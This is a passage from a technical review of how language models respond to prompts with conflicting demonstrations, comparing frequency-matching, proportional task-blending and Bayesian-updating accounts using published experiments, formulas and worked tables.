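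Measurement is harder when the model reasons before answering. Jiao and colleagues let models write up to 2,048 tokens, including step-by-step reasoning, before the final result. That reasoning may already have applied one rule, in which case the model will be nearly certain of its answer by the time it writes it. The probability of an answer given only the original prompt is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. There are too many chains to list, so a researcher has to estimate the probability by running the prompt repeatedly at temperature 1 and counting the answers. With 100 runs, an estimate near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish reliably between the 0.75 of exact matching and the 0.70 that the eight lines justify when the rule is chosen separately for each line.

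## The view that models blend the answers in proportion

On this view, a model that receives the "3@7" prompt carries out both copying tasks, and the probability of each answer reflects how much of the prompt supports it. Xiong and colleagues write the output as a weighted sum over the tasks that the prompt might specify:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})\approx\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

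The first factor is the distribution the model would produce if it attempted only one of the tasks. The second is the weight on that task, described as the model's inferred probability that the prompt specifies it. If a model copies without error, the first task always gives 3 and the second task always gives 7, so the probability of 3 equals the weight on the first task.

Xiong and colleagues call this an over-simplification of how a model operates. It also does not specify the weights. For example, a Bayesian observer who assumes a single rule with 10 per cent errors fits the same formula, with weights of 0.9998 and 0.0002. Blending in proportion requires the further assumption that each weight is close to the task's share of the demonstrations.

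Without that assumption, the formula fits almost any result. Any split of probability between 3 and 7 can be written as a weighted sum of the two copying tasks. The researcher also chooses which tasks to list. A split of 0.75 to 0.25 could come from two tasks with those weights, or from one task, "copy the first number three times in four", with a weight of 1. But experiments can test whether a model works out several tasks' answers to a new query at once, and whether the probabilities of those answers rise and fall with the shares.

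### Multiverses and simulators

The idea predates the experiments. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe language models as multiverse generators and present a writing tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, for exploring branching stories. They distinguish interpretational multiplicity, where a text has several possible readings, from dynamic multiplicity, where a situation can develop in several ways. In the "3@7" list, the multiplicity is interpretational for a reader who wonders which rule the writer was following, but only dynamic for one who knows that the writer picks a rule at random for each line.

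Xiong and colleagues also connect their results to a later description of language models as a superposition of simulators. This description compares the trained network to the laws of physics, and the characters and processes in its text to things that evolve under those laws. One network can produce many different writers, and when a prompt fits several of them, the next-token distribution covers what each might write. This makes a blend plausible but does not predict how large each writer's share will be.

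### Equal shares of every task

Xiong and colleagues used four sets of tasks to test three models: Meta's Llama-3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 72B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5.

| Input | Tasks | Share of each task |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to add | Give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish | 0.25 |
| A country's name | Give its capital, give its continent, or put the name in capital letters | 0.33 |
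| Two numbers joined by "@" | Copy the first, copy the second, or add them | 0.33 |
| A word | Give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case | 0.25 |

Each prompt contained 20 random demonstrations of each task in the set, in shuffled order, for a total of 60 or 80 before the query. The researchers ran 100 prompts for each set and calculated the model's probability for each task's correct answer.

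In all four sets, every model gave at least two tasks a median probability well above zero. The models were not just repeating outputs from the prompt, because to put probability on both "174" and "cent soixante-quatorze" after 91 + 83, a model has to add the numbers and express the result in two forms.

But the shares were far from equal. On the addition set, Llama-3 70B favoured digits and Qwen-1.5 72B favoured English words, while GPT-3.5 did not strongly favour any form. On the country set, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital. The demonstrations were balanced for all three models, so the differences probably come from the models themselves. The uneven probabilities in the worked case for KL divergence came from Llama-3 70B.

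On the letter set, all three models gave nearly zero probability to the answers for the two last-letter tasks, uppercase and lowercase, and a relatively large share went to outputs that fitted none of the four tasks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to some tasks being harder than others. Under the weighted sum, a model may give the last-letter tasks little weight, or it may give them a fair weight but get the letter wrong, which would send the probability to other letters. The large share on other outputs points towards the second explanation, but a prompt containing only last-letter demonstrations would be a better test. On the "@" set, by contrast, nearly all the probability went to the three correct answers.

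### Why the ratio has to vary

Prompts with equal numbers of demonstrations for each rule are a weak test of matching. A model could give equal probability to every answer it recognises as acceptable, regardless of how many demonstrations support each one. An observer who assumes a single rule would also give an even split, because the evidence for the two rules cancels out. The table shows the probability of the first rule's answer in a prompt with 20 demonstrations of two tasks.

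| Demonstrations of each rule | Matching | Indifference between the answers | One rule with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 9 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

All three accounts agree in the first row, but a single extra demonstration on one side makes the last account differ from the other two. The experiments with equal shares therefore show that a model can keep several tasks active at once, but they provide little evidence about whether it weights those tasks in proportion to their share of the examples.

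Xiong and colleagues did vary the ratio in a smaller pretrained model, Llama-3 8B. One test mixed the two copying tasks from the "3@7" prompt, and another mixed translating two-digit numbers into German and into Italian. In both, they plotted the average probability of each task's answer against its share of the demonstrations. They describe the relationship as more linear than the one they got by inserting blended activations into the network. This is the most direct evidence that a pretrained model responds to the shares themselves, since a model that ignored them would produce a flat line and one that always followed the majority would produce a step. But the evidence comes from only two pairs of tasks in one model, and they don't report a slope, which would show how close the line is to exact matching. A separate comparison of Qwen-1.5 models on three mixtures of six number tasks found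 that larger models matched the shares more closely.

### A small model that never saw a mixed prompt

Pretraining text contains many inconsistent lists, so a large model could have learned to blend answers simply by imitating them. To test whether blending requires such text, Xiong and colleagues trained a small network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It had 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

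The network learned eight retrieval tasks. Each input was a string of eight different characters, and each task was to return the character at one fixed position. For the string "kqwzmbtr", the second-position task returns "q" and the sixth-position task returns "b". For every training sequence, the researchers picked one task at random and used it for all the demonstrations, so no sequence mixed tasks. They trained the network to predict each output from the demonstrations before it.

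After training, the network received prompts that mixed the second-position and sixth-position tasks in varying ratios. At an even mix, each answer had a probability of roughly 0.5, and at other ratios each answer's probability followed its task's share of the examples. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the network learned to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 to a two-digit input and the test prompts mixed "add 2" with "add 6".

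These results matter because the training never rewarded matching. Every training sequence followed one task throughout, so the loss never scored a response to a mixed prompt. Even a Bayesian observer who knew exactly how the training sequences were generated could not predict the answer to such a prompt. The characters in a string are all different, so one output from the second position and one from the sixth together rule out all eight tasks, and the observer's calculation ends in zero divided by zero.

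If the observer allowed for a few errors, it could make a prediction, but one very different from matching the mixture ratio. Suppose it assumes a single task, with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong character spread evenly over the other seven. Each demonstration then shifts the odds by a factor of 0.99/(0.01/7), or 693. With 12 demonstrations of one task and 8 of the other, the odds for the majority task are 693⁴, about 230 billion to 1. The predicted probability of a task would therefore jump from near 0 to near 1 as its share of the demonstrations passed one half, whereas Xiong and colleagues report probabilities that follow the ratio. Blending seems to be how this network extends a skill learned on consistent prompts to inconsistent ones.

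The setting was unusually favourable to an even result. Training picked each task equally often, so the network was unlikely to favour one, and the tasks within each family were closely related. A pretrained model has been trained on far more examples of addition in digits than in French words. This difference in frequency may explain why the small network followed the ratio so closely while the large models favoured some tasks, though the experiment did not test this.

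### What the seven-layer construction proves

Xiong and colleagues also prove that a transformer with seven layers can perform several tasks in superposition and weight them by the demonstrations. The network has one attention head per task in each layer. Its width grows with the size of the input vectors and with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so long prompts do not require an enormous network. Applied to the "3@7" prompt, the construction would work as follows:

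1. The network uses the equals signs to mark the positions that hold outputs.
2. It applies both copying tasks to every demonstration and compares the results with the output shown. For 5@2=5, copying the first number leaves a difference of 0 and copying the second leaves a difference of 3.
3. It turns each difference close to zero into a 1 and every other difference into a 0.
4. It averages these values over the eight demonstrations, which gives 0.75 for the first task and 0.25 for the second.
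5. It applies both tasks to 3@7 and weights the two answers by those averages.

The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, so a transformer can run several tasks and count their demonstrations in a single pass. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that training will find those weights. It also does not favour matching over majority choice, since the proof does not rule out another transformer that computes the same averages and keeps only the largest. There is some evidence that real models represent competing rules together. Jiao and colleagues detected both rules in the models' activations when one of four demonstrations conflicted with the rest.

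A further difficulty arises at the softmax, the last step of a real language model. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, shows that blending two sets of logits does not blend the probabilities in the same proportion. If *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ are the distributions for two separate tasks, and the network averages their logits with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the result is

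$$q_w(y)\propto q_A(y)^{\,w}\;q_B(y)^{\,1-w}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, while the formula for the blending view is an ordinary weighted average. Suppose a model can answer only 3 or 7, and is equally confident in each task's answer when it performs that task alone. With logits blended three to one, the probability of 3 depends on that confidence:

| Confidence in each task alone | Probability of 3 if the probabilities blend | Probability of 3 if the logits blend |
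|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.7495 | 0.97 |

A network that averaged its tasks' logits would give the majority task's answer more probability than that task's share of the examples whenever it was good at both tasks. If it performs each task almost perfectly, it must shrink the difference between the logits for the probabilities to match the shares. Averaging alone therefore does not explain the straight lines that Xiong and colleagues describe.

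### One task per answer

An answer tends to settle on one task after its first token, which is called generation collapse. The blend therefore shows up across repeated runs of a prompt rather than within a single answer. A user who runs the 91 + 83 prompt many times will see several kinds of answer, but rarely one that is half French and half Spanish.

Xiong and colleagues treat this as a limitation because it prevents a user from getting the results of several tasks from one run. But it is consistent with the weighted sum. If the formula describes whole answers, the first token should change the weights. Any task that could not have produced that token drops out, and the remaining weights rise until they sum to one again. A model that kept its original weights at every token would produce answers that mixed languages in ways no demonstration did.

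The collapse can also come after the first token. If the tasks are "add 2" and "add 6" and the query is 41, the answers are 43 and 47. Both begin with 4, so if a model writes one digit at a time, the first token gives no information about the task and the blend appears in the second digit.

Generation collapse within an answer does not mean that a model will settle on one task for all later queries. Suppose a user adds the model's answer to the "3@7" list as a ninth demonstration, asks a new query, and repeats the process. A model that matches exactly will give the first rule a probability of 6/8 on the first query, then 7/9 or 6/9 depending on its answer, and so on. This process is a Pólya urn. The share of first-rule answers varies early on, then settles at a value that differs from run to run. Starting from six demonstrations against two, that value averages 0.75 with a standard deviation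 of 0.14. Starting from 60 against 20, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. Matching therefore predicts that the model will usually keep using both rules as the list grows. A model that treated each new line as evidence for a single rule would eventually use just one, apart from occasional errors, so this test could help distinguish the two views.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that new decoding methods might preserve the blend throughout an answer. They point to superposed decoding, which feeds the model a combination of several tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input) and produces several continuations from a single pass. Backour's analysis of a related approach, in which the model's blended output becomes its next input, suggests that proportions are hard to preserve this way. Suppose each of two possible continuations favours its own next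 token over the other's by 55 to 1. If the logits blend linearly, a mixture that starts at 75 to 25 moves to 88 to 12 after one step and 95 to 5 after two, and eventually settles near 98 to 2. If each continuation favours its own token by less than about 7 to 1, the mixture drifts towards an even split instead. In tests with the 2026 models Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, the preferences were mostly strong enough to amplify the majority.

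### Newer models

Xiong and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, although their paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the weighted-sum idea in newer models, but neither uses prompts with conflicting examples.

Backour built single input vectors by mixing the embeddings of several words. One was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and the model had to name its colour in one word. A faithful blend would give red a probability of 50 per cent, but the average over six sets of words and ten phrasings of the question was 99.5 per cent. Backour also scored how well the final layer preserved two-way blends, from 0 for a hard switch at one half to 1 for exact preservation. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13, while untrained networks with the same architecture averaged 0.61, so training had made the model much worse at preserving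 blends.

This result limits the blending view but does not refute it, because a network could count demonstrations accurately and still fail to interpret a vector halfway between "blood" and "grass". Such a vector corresponds to no token, and none appeared in pretraining. A prompt with conflicting demonstrations, by contrast, contains only ordinary tokens, each in its own position, and attention can gather information from all of them.

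Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put the mixture into the training data instead, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google chat model, on 1,500 short transcripts, half written as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Each question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the fine-tuned model gave each name a probability close to 0.5. When the researchers supplied the opening "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", the model then behaved as the named character.

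The weighted sum describes this model well. Further training changed one factor in the formula, the weights on the two characters, while the other, their behaviour, stayed much the same. When the researchers rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A, the probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. The model then refused every question with label B, though the questions were otherwise identical. But the even split is less surprising here than in a mixed prompt, because the earlier fine-tuning directly rewarded the model for reproducing the proportions in its data.

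Barzdukas and colleagues also found that measuring accuracy at temperature zero can distort the apparent proportions of a blend. Alice's probability roughly doubled, so accuracy on label A should have roughly doubled too, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. They traced the discrepancy to temperature zero, which magnified small imbalances between Alice and Bob in the original mixture. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the weighted sum predicts.

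## The view that models treat examples as evidence

The weighted sum that Xiong and colleagues propose does not specify how a task's weight is determined. On the evidence view, Bayes' rule determines it. Pretraining gives a model initial probabilities for the processes that produce text, based on how common each one is, and the demonstrations shift probability towards the processes that were likely to produce them. Each line of the "3@7" prompt that copies the first number would therefore support the first-number rule by an amount that depends on how often such lists contain exceptions.

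### Inferring a shared concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model that has only ever predicted text can learn from examples in a prompt. Their answer starts from the coherence of long documents. A biography stays with one person and a price list keeps one format, so a model predicts the later lines better if it can work out from the earlier ones what kind of document it has. Xie and colleagues call the property that ties a document together a latent concept. Demonstrations in a prompt usually share a concept too, and a model can infer it in the same way:

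$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int P(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;P(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{concept})\;P(\text{concept})$$

The top line is the weighted sum again, written as an integral because concepts may form a continuous range. The bottom line gives the weights, which depend on how well each concept explains the prompt and how common it was in training. A concept's weight need not equal the share of demonstrations that fit it.

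A prompt differs from an ordinary document because it joins unrelated examples end to end. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still learn from such prompts when its pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token from each one. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on a small synthetic dataset called GINC. Both learned from examples in the prompt, so the ability does not depend on the transformer design. The order of the examples also affected the results, although an observer who considers the order irrelevant would make the same prediction for any arrangement.

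The theory assumes that the demonstrations share a concept, but conflicting demonstrations may not. It can cover the "3@7" list only if the possible concepts include rules with exceptions or processes that switch between rules. Those two assumptions gave probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70 for a 3 on the next line, so the Bayesian account does not give a definite prediction until someone specifies the model's prior over concepts.

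### Coin flips as conflicting examples

A list of coin flips is the simplest conflicting prompt. If the list reports one head followed by two tails, the outputs disagree even though every flip has the same input. Even a contrived rule about the inputs, which could explain the conflict in the "3@7" list, can't explain this one. The task requires no skill beyond writing "heads" or "tails", and Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that the next flip is heads, which is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) under a uniform prior.

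People usually treat coin flips as independent random events, so a coin prompt tests only the case in which each output is independent of the others. In that case, the Bayesian prediction soon becomes almost identical to matching, so a model that follows the Bayesian curve on long sequences supports both views.

Short sequences make it easier to distinguish frequency matching from Bayesian updating. After a single head, matching gives heads a probability of 1, while updating from a uniform prior gives two thirds. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions with both the Bayesian predictions and the observed frequencies. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, and the difference was largest when there were few observations. This is evidence against exact matching, at least for simple random sequences.

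### Starting preferences, stated biases and flips

Gupta and colleagues first measured what several open models predict before they see any flips. Across 50 phrasings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured heads. The researchers then added a statement to the prompt that the flips come up heads X per cent of the time. The statement had little effect on base models, which gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent whatever X was. Chat models came somewhat closer to the stated bias, mainly when it was near 0 or 100 per cent.

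Actual flips had much more effect. Just three brought Llama-3.1-8B's predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and longer sequences brought them closer still, but a gap remained even after 100 flips.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors and consider the updating broadly Bayesian. This explains errors at the start of a sequence better than those at the end. Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to seven heads and three tails, and the prompt then shows 25 heads in 100 flips. Correct updating gives 32/110, or 0.29, so even a fairly strong preference for heads would raise the prediction only 0.04 above the observed rate of 0.25. A larger error after 100 flips would require either a prior equivalent to many more flips or a fault in the updating.

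### Older flips count for less

To examine the updating, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 75 per cent for the first half and 25 per cent for the second. They compared the models' running predictions with a method that gradually forgets. It keeps a count of heads, *h*, and a count of tails, *t*, and multiplies both by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

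$$h\leftarrow\gamma h+[\text{head}],\qquad t\leftarrow\gamma t+[\text{tail}],\qquad P(\text{heads})=\frac{h}{h+t}$$

The brackets equal 1 if the new flip has that result and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian counting. With γ below 1, a flip *k* places before the latest one has weight γᵏ, and the total weight approaches 1/(1 − γ) as the sequence grows. For the base model Mistral-7B, the best-fitting γ was 0.69, which limits the total weight to that of about three flips at full weight.

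The same calculation, with both counts starting at 1, applies to a prompt with six majority examples followed by two minority examples.

| Examples so far | Majority count | Minority count | Probability of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Six majority | 2.99 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Six majority, one minority | 2.06 | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| Six majority, two minority | 1.42 | 1.74 | 0.45 |

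Counting without discounting gives a probability of 0.70 whatever the order of the examples. With γ = 0.69, the two latest examples outweigh the six before them. If the minority examples came first, the probability would be 0.93. In the actual "3@7" prompt, where they are third and last, it would be 0.62.

The fitted values vary widely between models. The last two columns apply each one to the same six-to-two prompt.

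| Model | Fitted γ | Majority answer, minority examples last | Majority answer, minority examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.10 | above 0.99 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 0.11 | above 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
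| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Discounting could explain why the gap remains after 100 flips. With γ = 0.69 and a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the prediction varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19, no matter how many flips the prompt contains. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention on a group of flips and how well the prediction fitted the Bayesian one, which suggests that unequal attention does not cause the discounting.

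Forgetting is reasonable for an observer who thinks the coin may change, and in these sequences it did. The fitted values may therefore overstate how much the same models would discount earlier examples in a stable list. The Bayesian description is also much less informative at the low end of the table. With γ = 0.33, the latest flip carries two thirds of the total weight, so the model is close to repeating the last output.

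### When evidence accumulates slowly

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments using prompts with up to 128 examples. Each example contained the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and a yes or no answer that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. At first the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rarely gave the persona's answer. As the researchers added examples, the probability of that answer rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

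Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer after *N* examples is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the prior preference, *c* sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional examples lose value. Converting log-odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If *b* = −4, *c* = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 0.02 with no examples, 0.12 with four, 0.50 with 16 and 0.98 with 64. The last 48 examples add only as much evidence as the first 16.

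The examples in these prompts all agree, so a model that only matched the share of examples giving each answer would give the persona's answer a probability of 1 from the first example. The gradual rise shows that the amount of evidence matters as well as the share. A prior combined with simple counting would also produce a gradual rise, but its odds would grow at most in proportion to the number of examples, so going from 32 to 128 could multiply them by no more than four. With the illustrative values above, the same increase multiplies the odds by almost 290.

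The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personas. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on data they had not used to fit it, but those data differed from the fitting data in the strength of steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. Steering shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change in the prior would. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula extends to longer prompts. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and a smooth average could hide abrupt switches on individual prompts.

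They did not test conflicting examples, but their derivation implies a prediction for them. The evidence for an answer depends on how many examples support it minus how many oppose it, discounted for length. If a share *s* of the examples supports one answer, the log-odds become

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c\,(2s-1)\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

In the table, the share stays at 75 per cent and only the length changes. The last column uses *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and α = 0.5.

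| Examples for each answer | Matching | Separate choice for each example, uniform prior | Slowly accumulating evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 24 and 8 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 60 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Under matching, the number of examples has no effect if the majority's share stays the same, whereas under evidence accumulation, adding examples eventually makes the majority answer almost certain. The parameter α determines which account the formula is closer to. At α = 0, each additional majority example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the majority answer, as it does for an observer who assumes one rule with a known error rate. At α = 1, the probability of the majority answer depends only on the majority's share of the examples, though it need not equal that share.

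### The martingale test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models' predictions form a martingale, as a Bayesian observer's do when the order of the observations carries no information. In a martingale, the average prediction after one more observation equals the present prediction. An observer who expected the prediction to rise on average ought to have raised it already. For the six-to-two list, an observer with a uniform prior gives the majority answer a probability of 0.70. If the next line shows that answer, the probability rises to 8/11, and if not, it falls to 7/11. The average is 0.70 × 8/11 + 0.30 × 7/11, or 0.70.

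Falck and colleagues found violations of this requirement in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not change with the amount of data in the way Bayesian theory requires, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

However, the violations do not favour matching, because a model that matches exactly would pass the test. It gives the majority answer in the six-to-two list a probability of 0.75, and its expected probability after one more line is 0.75 × 7/9 + 0.25 × 6/9, which is also 0.75. Discounted counting also passes for any value of γ, even though its predictions depend on order. A model that exaggerates majorities fails. For example, a model that squares the odds gives the majority answer a probability of 0.90, but its expected probability after one more line is 0.91. The uncertainty result is easier to reconcile with discounting, because a model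 whose total evidence stops growing at three flips should not become more certain after that.

One main reply from defenders of the Bayesian account is that a test of this kind rejects a combination of assumptions, not the Bayesian account alone. A Bayesian observer who thinks that the coin may change, or that later examples are more relevant, should respond to the order of the examples. This is correct, but it makes the account harder to refute, because some set of expectations can justify almost any response. The account remains informative only if researchers specify the expectations in advance or show that the same ones predict behaviour in new prompts.

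In the other reply, Chlon and colleagues trace the effect of order to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position, and measure how much it adds to the model's loss. Over a whole sequence, the expected extra log loss relative to a Bayesian predictor equals the sum of the KL divergences at each step, so a model can be slightly or badly non-Bayesian. They conclude that models can be close to Bayesian on average but depart from it in a particular case. The average result therefore doesn't guarantee a near-Bayesian answer to a single "3@7" prompt with its examples in a fixed order.

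### Belief updating in conversation

In the BayesBench coin test, Samanta and colleagues gave seven chat models one flip per message, up to 100 flips, from coins with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of heads. At each measurement, the message also stated the running totals and asked for the next result. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to one half, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues therefore think the Bayesian behaviour in the earlier coin experiments depends heavily on circumstances.

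The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. Qwen 2.5 3B's average error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten per message and 0.18 with all 100 in one message. A Bayesian observer would make the same prediction in all three cases, because the flips carry the same information.

The film-rating test examines both parts of the Bayesian formula, because a model has to infer the viewer's type and then use it to predict a rating for another film. A Bayesian observer's prediction would follow from its beliefs about type. From the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to the 70-billion-parameter version, the total variation distance from the ideal beliefs about type fell from 0.61 to 0.45, but the distance from the ideal rating prediction rose from 0.28 to 0.53. The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because their prompts gave only each type's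 average rating for a film, while the ideal observer used the full distribution of ratings. But this disadvantage was the same for both models, so it does not easily explain why the predictions got worse as the inferences improved.

### Continuing a sequence and stating an estimate

A model can express a prediction about a coin in two ways. It can continue the sequence of tosses, where its prediction is the probability it assigns to heads as the next token, or it can state an estimate, such as how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. An ideal observer derives both predictions from the same posterior, so they agree. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also agree in language models.

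The models received evidence either as a record, which lists every outcome, or as a summary, which gives only the numbers of heads and tails. Other prompts stated a probability directly. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the results depended on both the form of the evidence and the kind of answer requested. A slope of 1 would mean that the answer fully follows the share of heads in the evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuation followed a record of 64 outcomes with a slope of 0.74, but a stated probability with a slope of only 0.01. The three models' estimates of the number of heads in 100 tosses showed the opposite pattern, following a record with slopes of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32, and statements mostly with slopes of 0.5 to 1.

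This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues found that base models ignored stated biases. They measured the continuation, which a stated bias barely affects in some models, even when those models can use it to answer a question. If they had measured only estimates, they might have concluded that models ignore the flips. Having the model count is one way to make its estimate reflect the flips. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in the record aloud, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.96.

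A model's estimate can also match the observed share when a Bayesian estimate would not. In the coin-estimation procedure from *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, GPT-4o mini behaved as if it always scaled up the observed share, even at temperature 1. Scaling up eight heads in ten flips gives 80 heads in the next 100, whereas an observer with a uniform prior would expect 75. Other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave more varied answers.

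For the "3@7" prompt, the relevant measure is how the model continues the text. If the model were asked which rule the list follows, or what share of the lines copy the first number, its answer might follow the examples much more or much less closely than its continuation does.

### How much evidence a prediction is worth

Two observers can make the same prediction with very different amounts of evidence. Under a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of one half, but the next toss should change the prediction far more in the shorter sequence. Li and colleagues call this resistance to change the weight of a belief. They measure it by giving a model old evidence with a share π of heads, adding *m* new observations with a share κ, and fitting

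$$p=p_0+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope *a* measures the remaining influence of the old evidence, and *S* measures the influence of the *m* new observations. The quantity *w* = *ma*/*S* expresses the old evidence as an equivalent number of new observations. An ideal observer with a uniform prior who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* is 64. Exact matching also gives 64, so a different value would count against both accounts.

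Across nine chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 observations carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The weight also depended on the question, as these results for five models show. The ideal value is 64 in every case.

| Model | Record, heads in 100 tosses | Summary, heads in 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
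|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

These differences can be large enough to affect an answer. Suppose 64 old tosses contain 48 heads, and 16 new ones contain four. Ignoring the prior, the combined evidence gives heads a probability of 0.65. The probability falls to 0.55 if the old tosses count as only 24, and rises to 0.69 if they count as 128. Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, using records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate. After 16 identical new observations, the estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models they tested this way.

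The measurements also cast doubt on a single discount factor. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always discounted with γ = 0.47, the old record would count for far less than one observation after 16 new flips. Li and colleagues found that it counted for 17 observations in this model's continuation. When they put the new outcomes on the same line as the old record instead of on a new line, the new outcomes hardly affected the continuation. The weight of recent outcomes therefore seems to depend on the layout of the text, and a value of γ from one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

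Li and colleagues propose that models reconstruct a prediction from the text each time rather than storing a count of the evidence behind it. Steering experiments partly support this. In two 8-billion-parameter models, steering with a vector could produce the same prediction as a long record, but 16 new observations removed most of the effect. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the effect lasted about as well as a real record's.

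Written reasoning largely corrected the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then weighted the 64 observations as if there were 58 to 67 of them, whether the observations came as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both forms a weight close to 64. These results show that a model can weigh examples almost exactly as evidence when it calculates explicitly, but not that it does so when it continues a list directly.

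### When training produces Bayesian behaviour

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on data from known processes. In one experiment, each training sequence listed balls drawn, with replacement, from one of a fixed set of urns. A network could learn to predict the next ball in two ways. A memorising predictor uses only the urns from training and weights them by how well they explain the sequence. A generalising predictor allows for every possible mixture of balls, so it counts the balls of each type and adds one to each total.

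With two colours, these predictors correspond to the two ideal answers for a six-to-two list. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 10 per cent. After six red balls and two blue ones, the memorising predictor assigns nearly all the probability to the mostly red urn, and a probability of 0.90 that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor gives 0.70. Both predictors are Bayesian, but with different priors.

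The experiments, which used more types of ball, showed that the number of urns and the length of training determined which predictor the network resembled. With many urns, it behaved like the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number, it often generalised at first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity:

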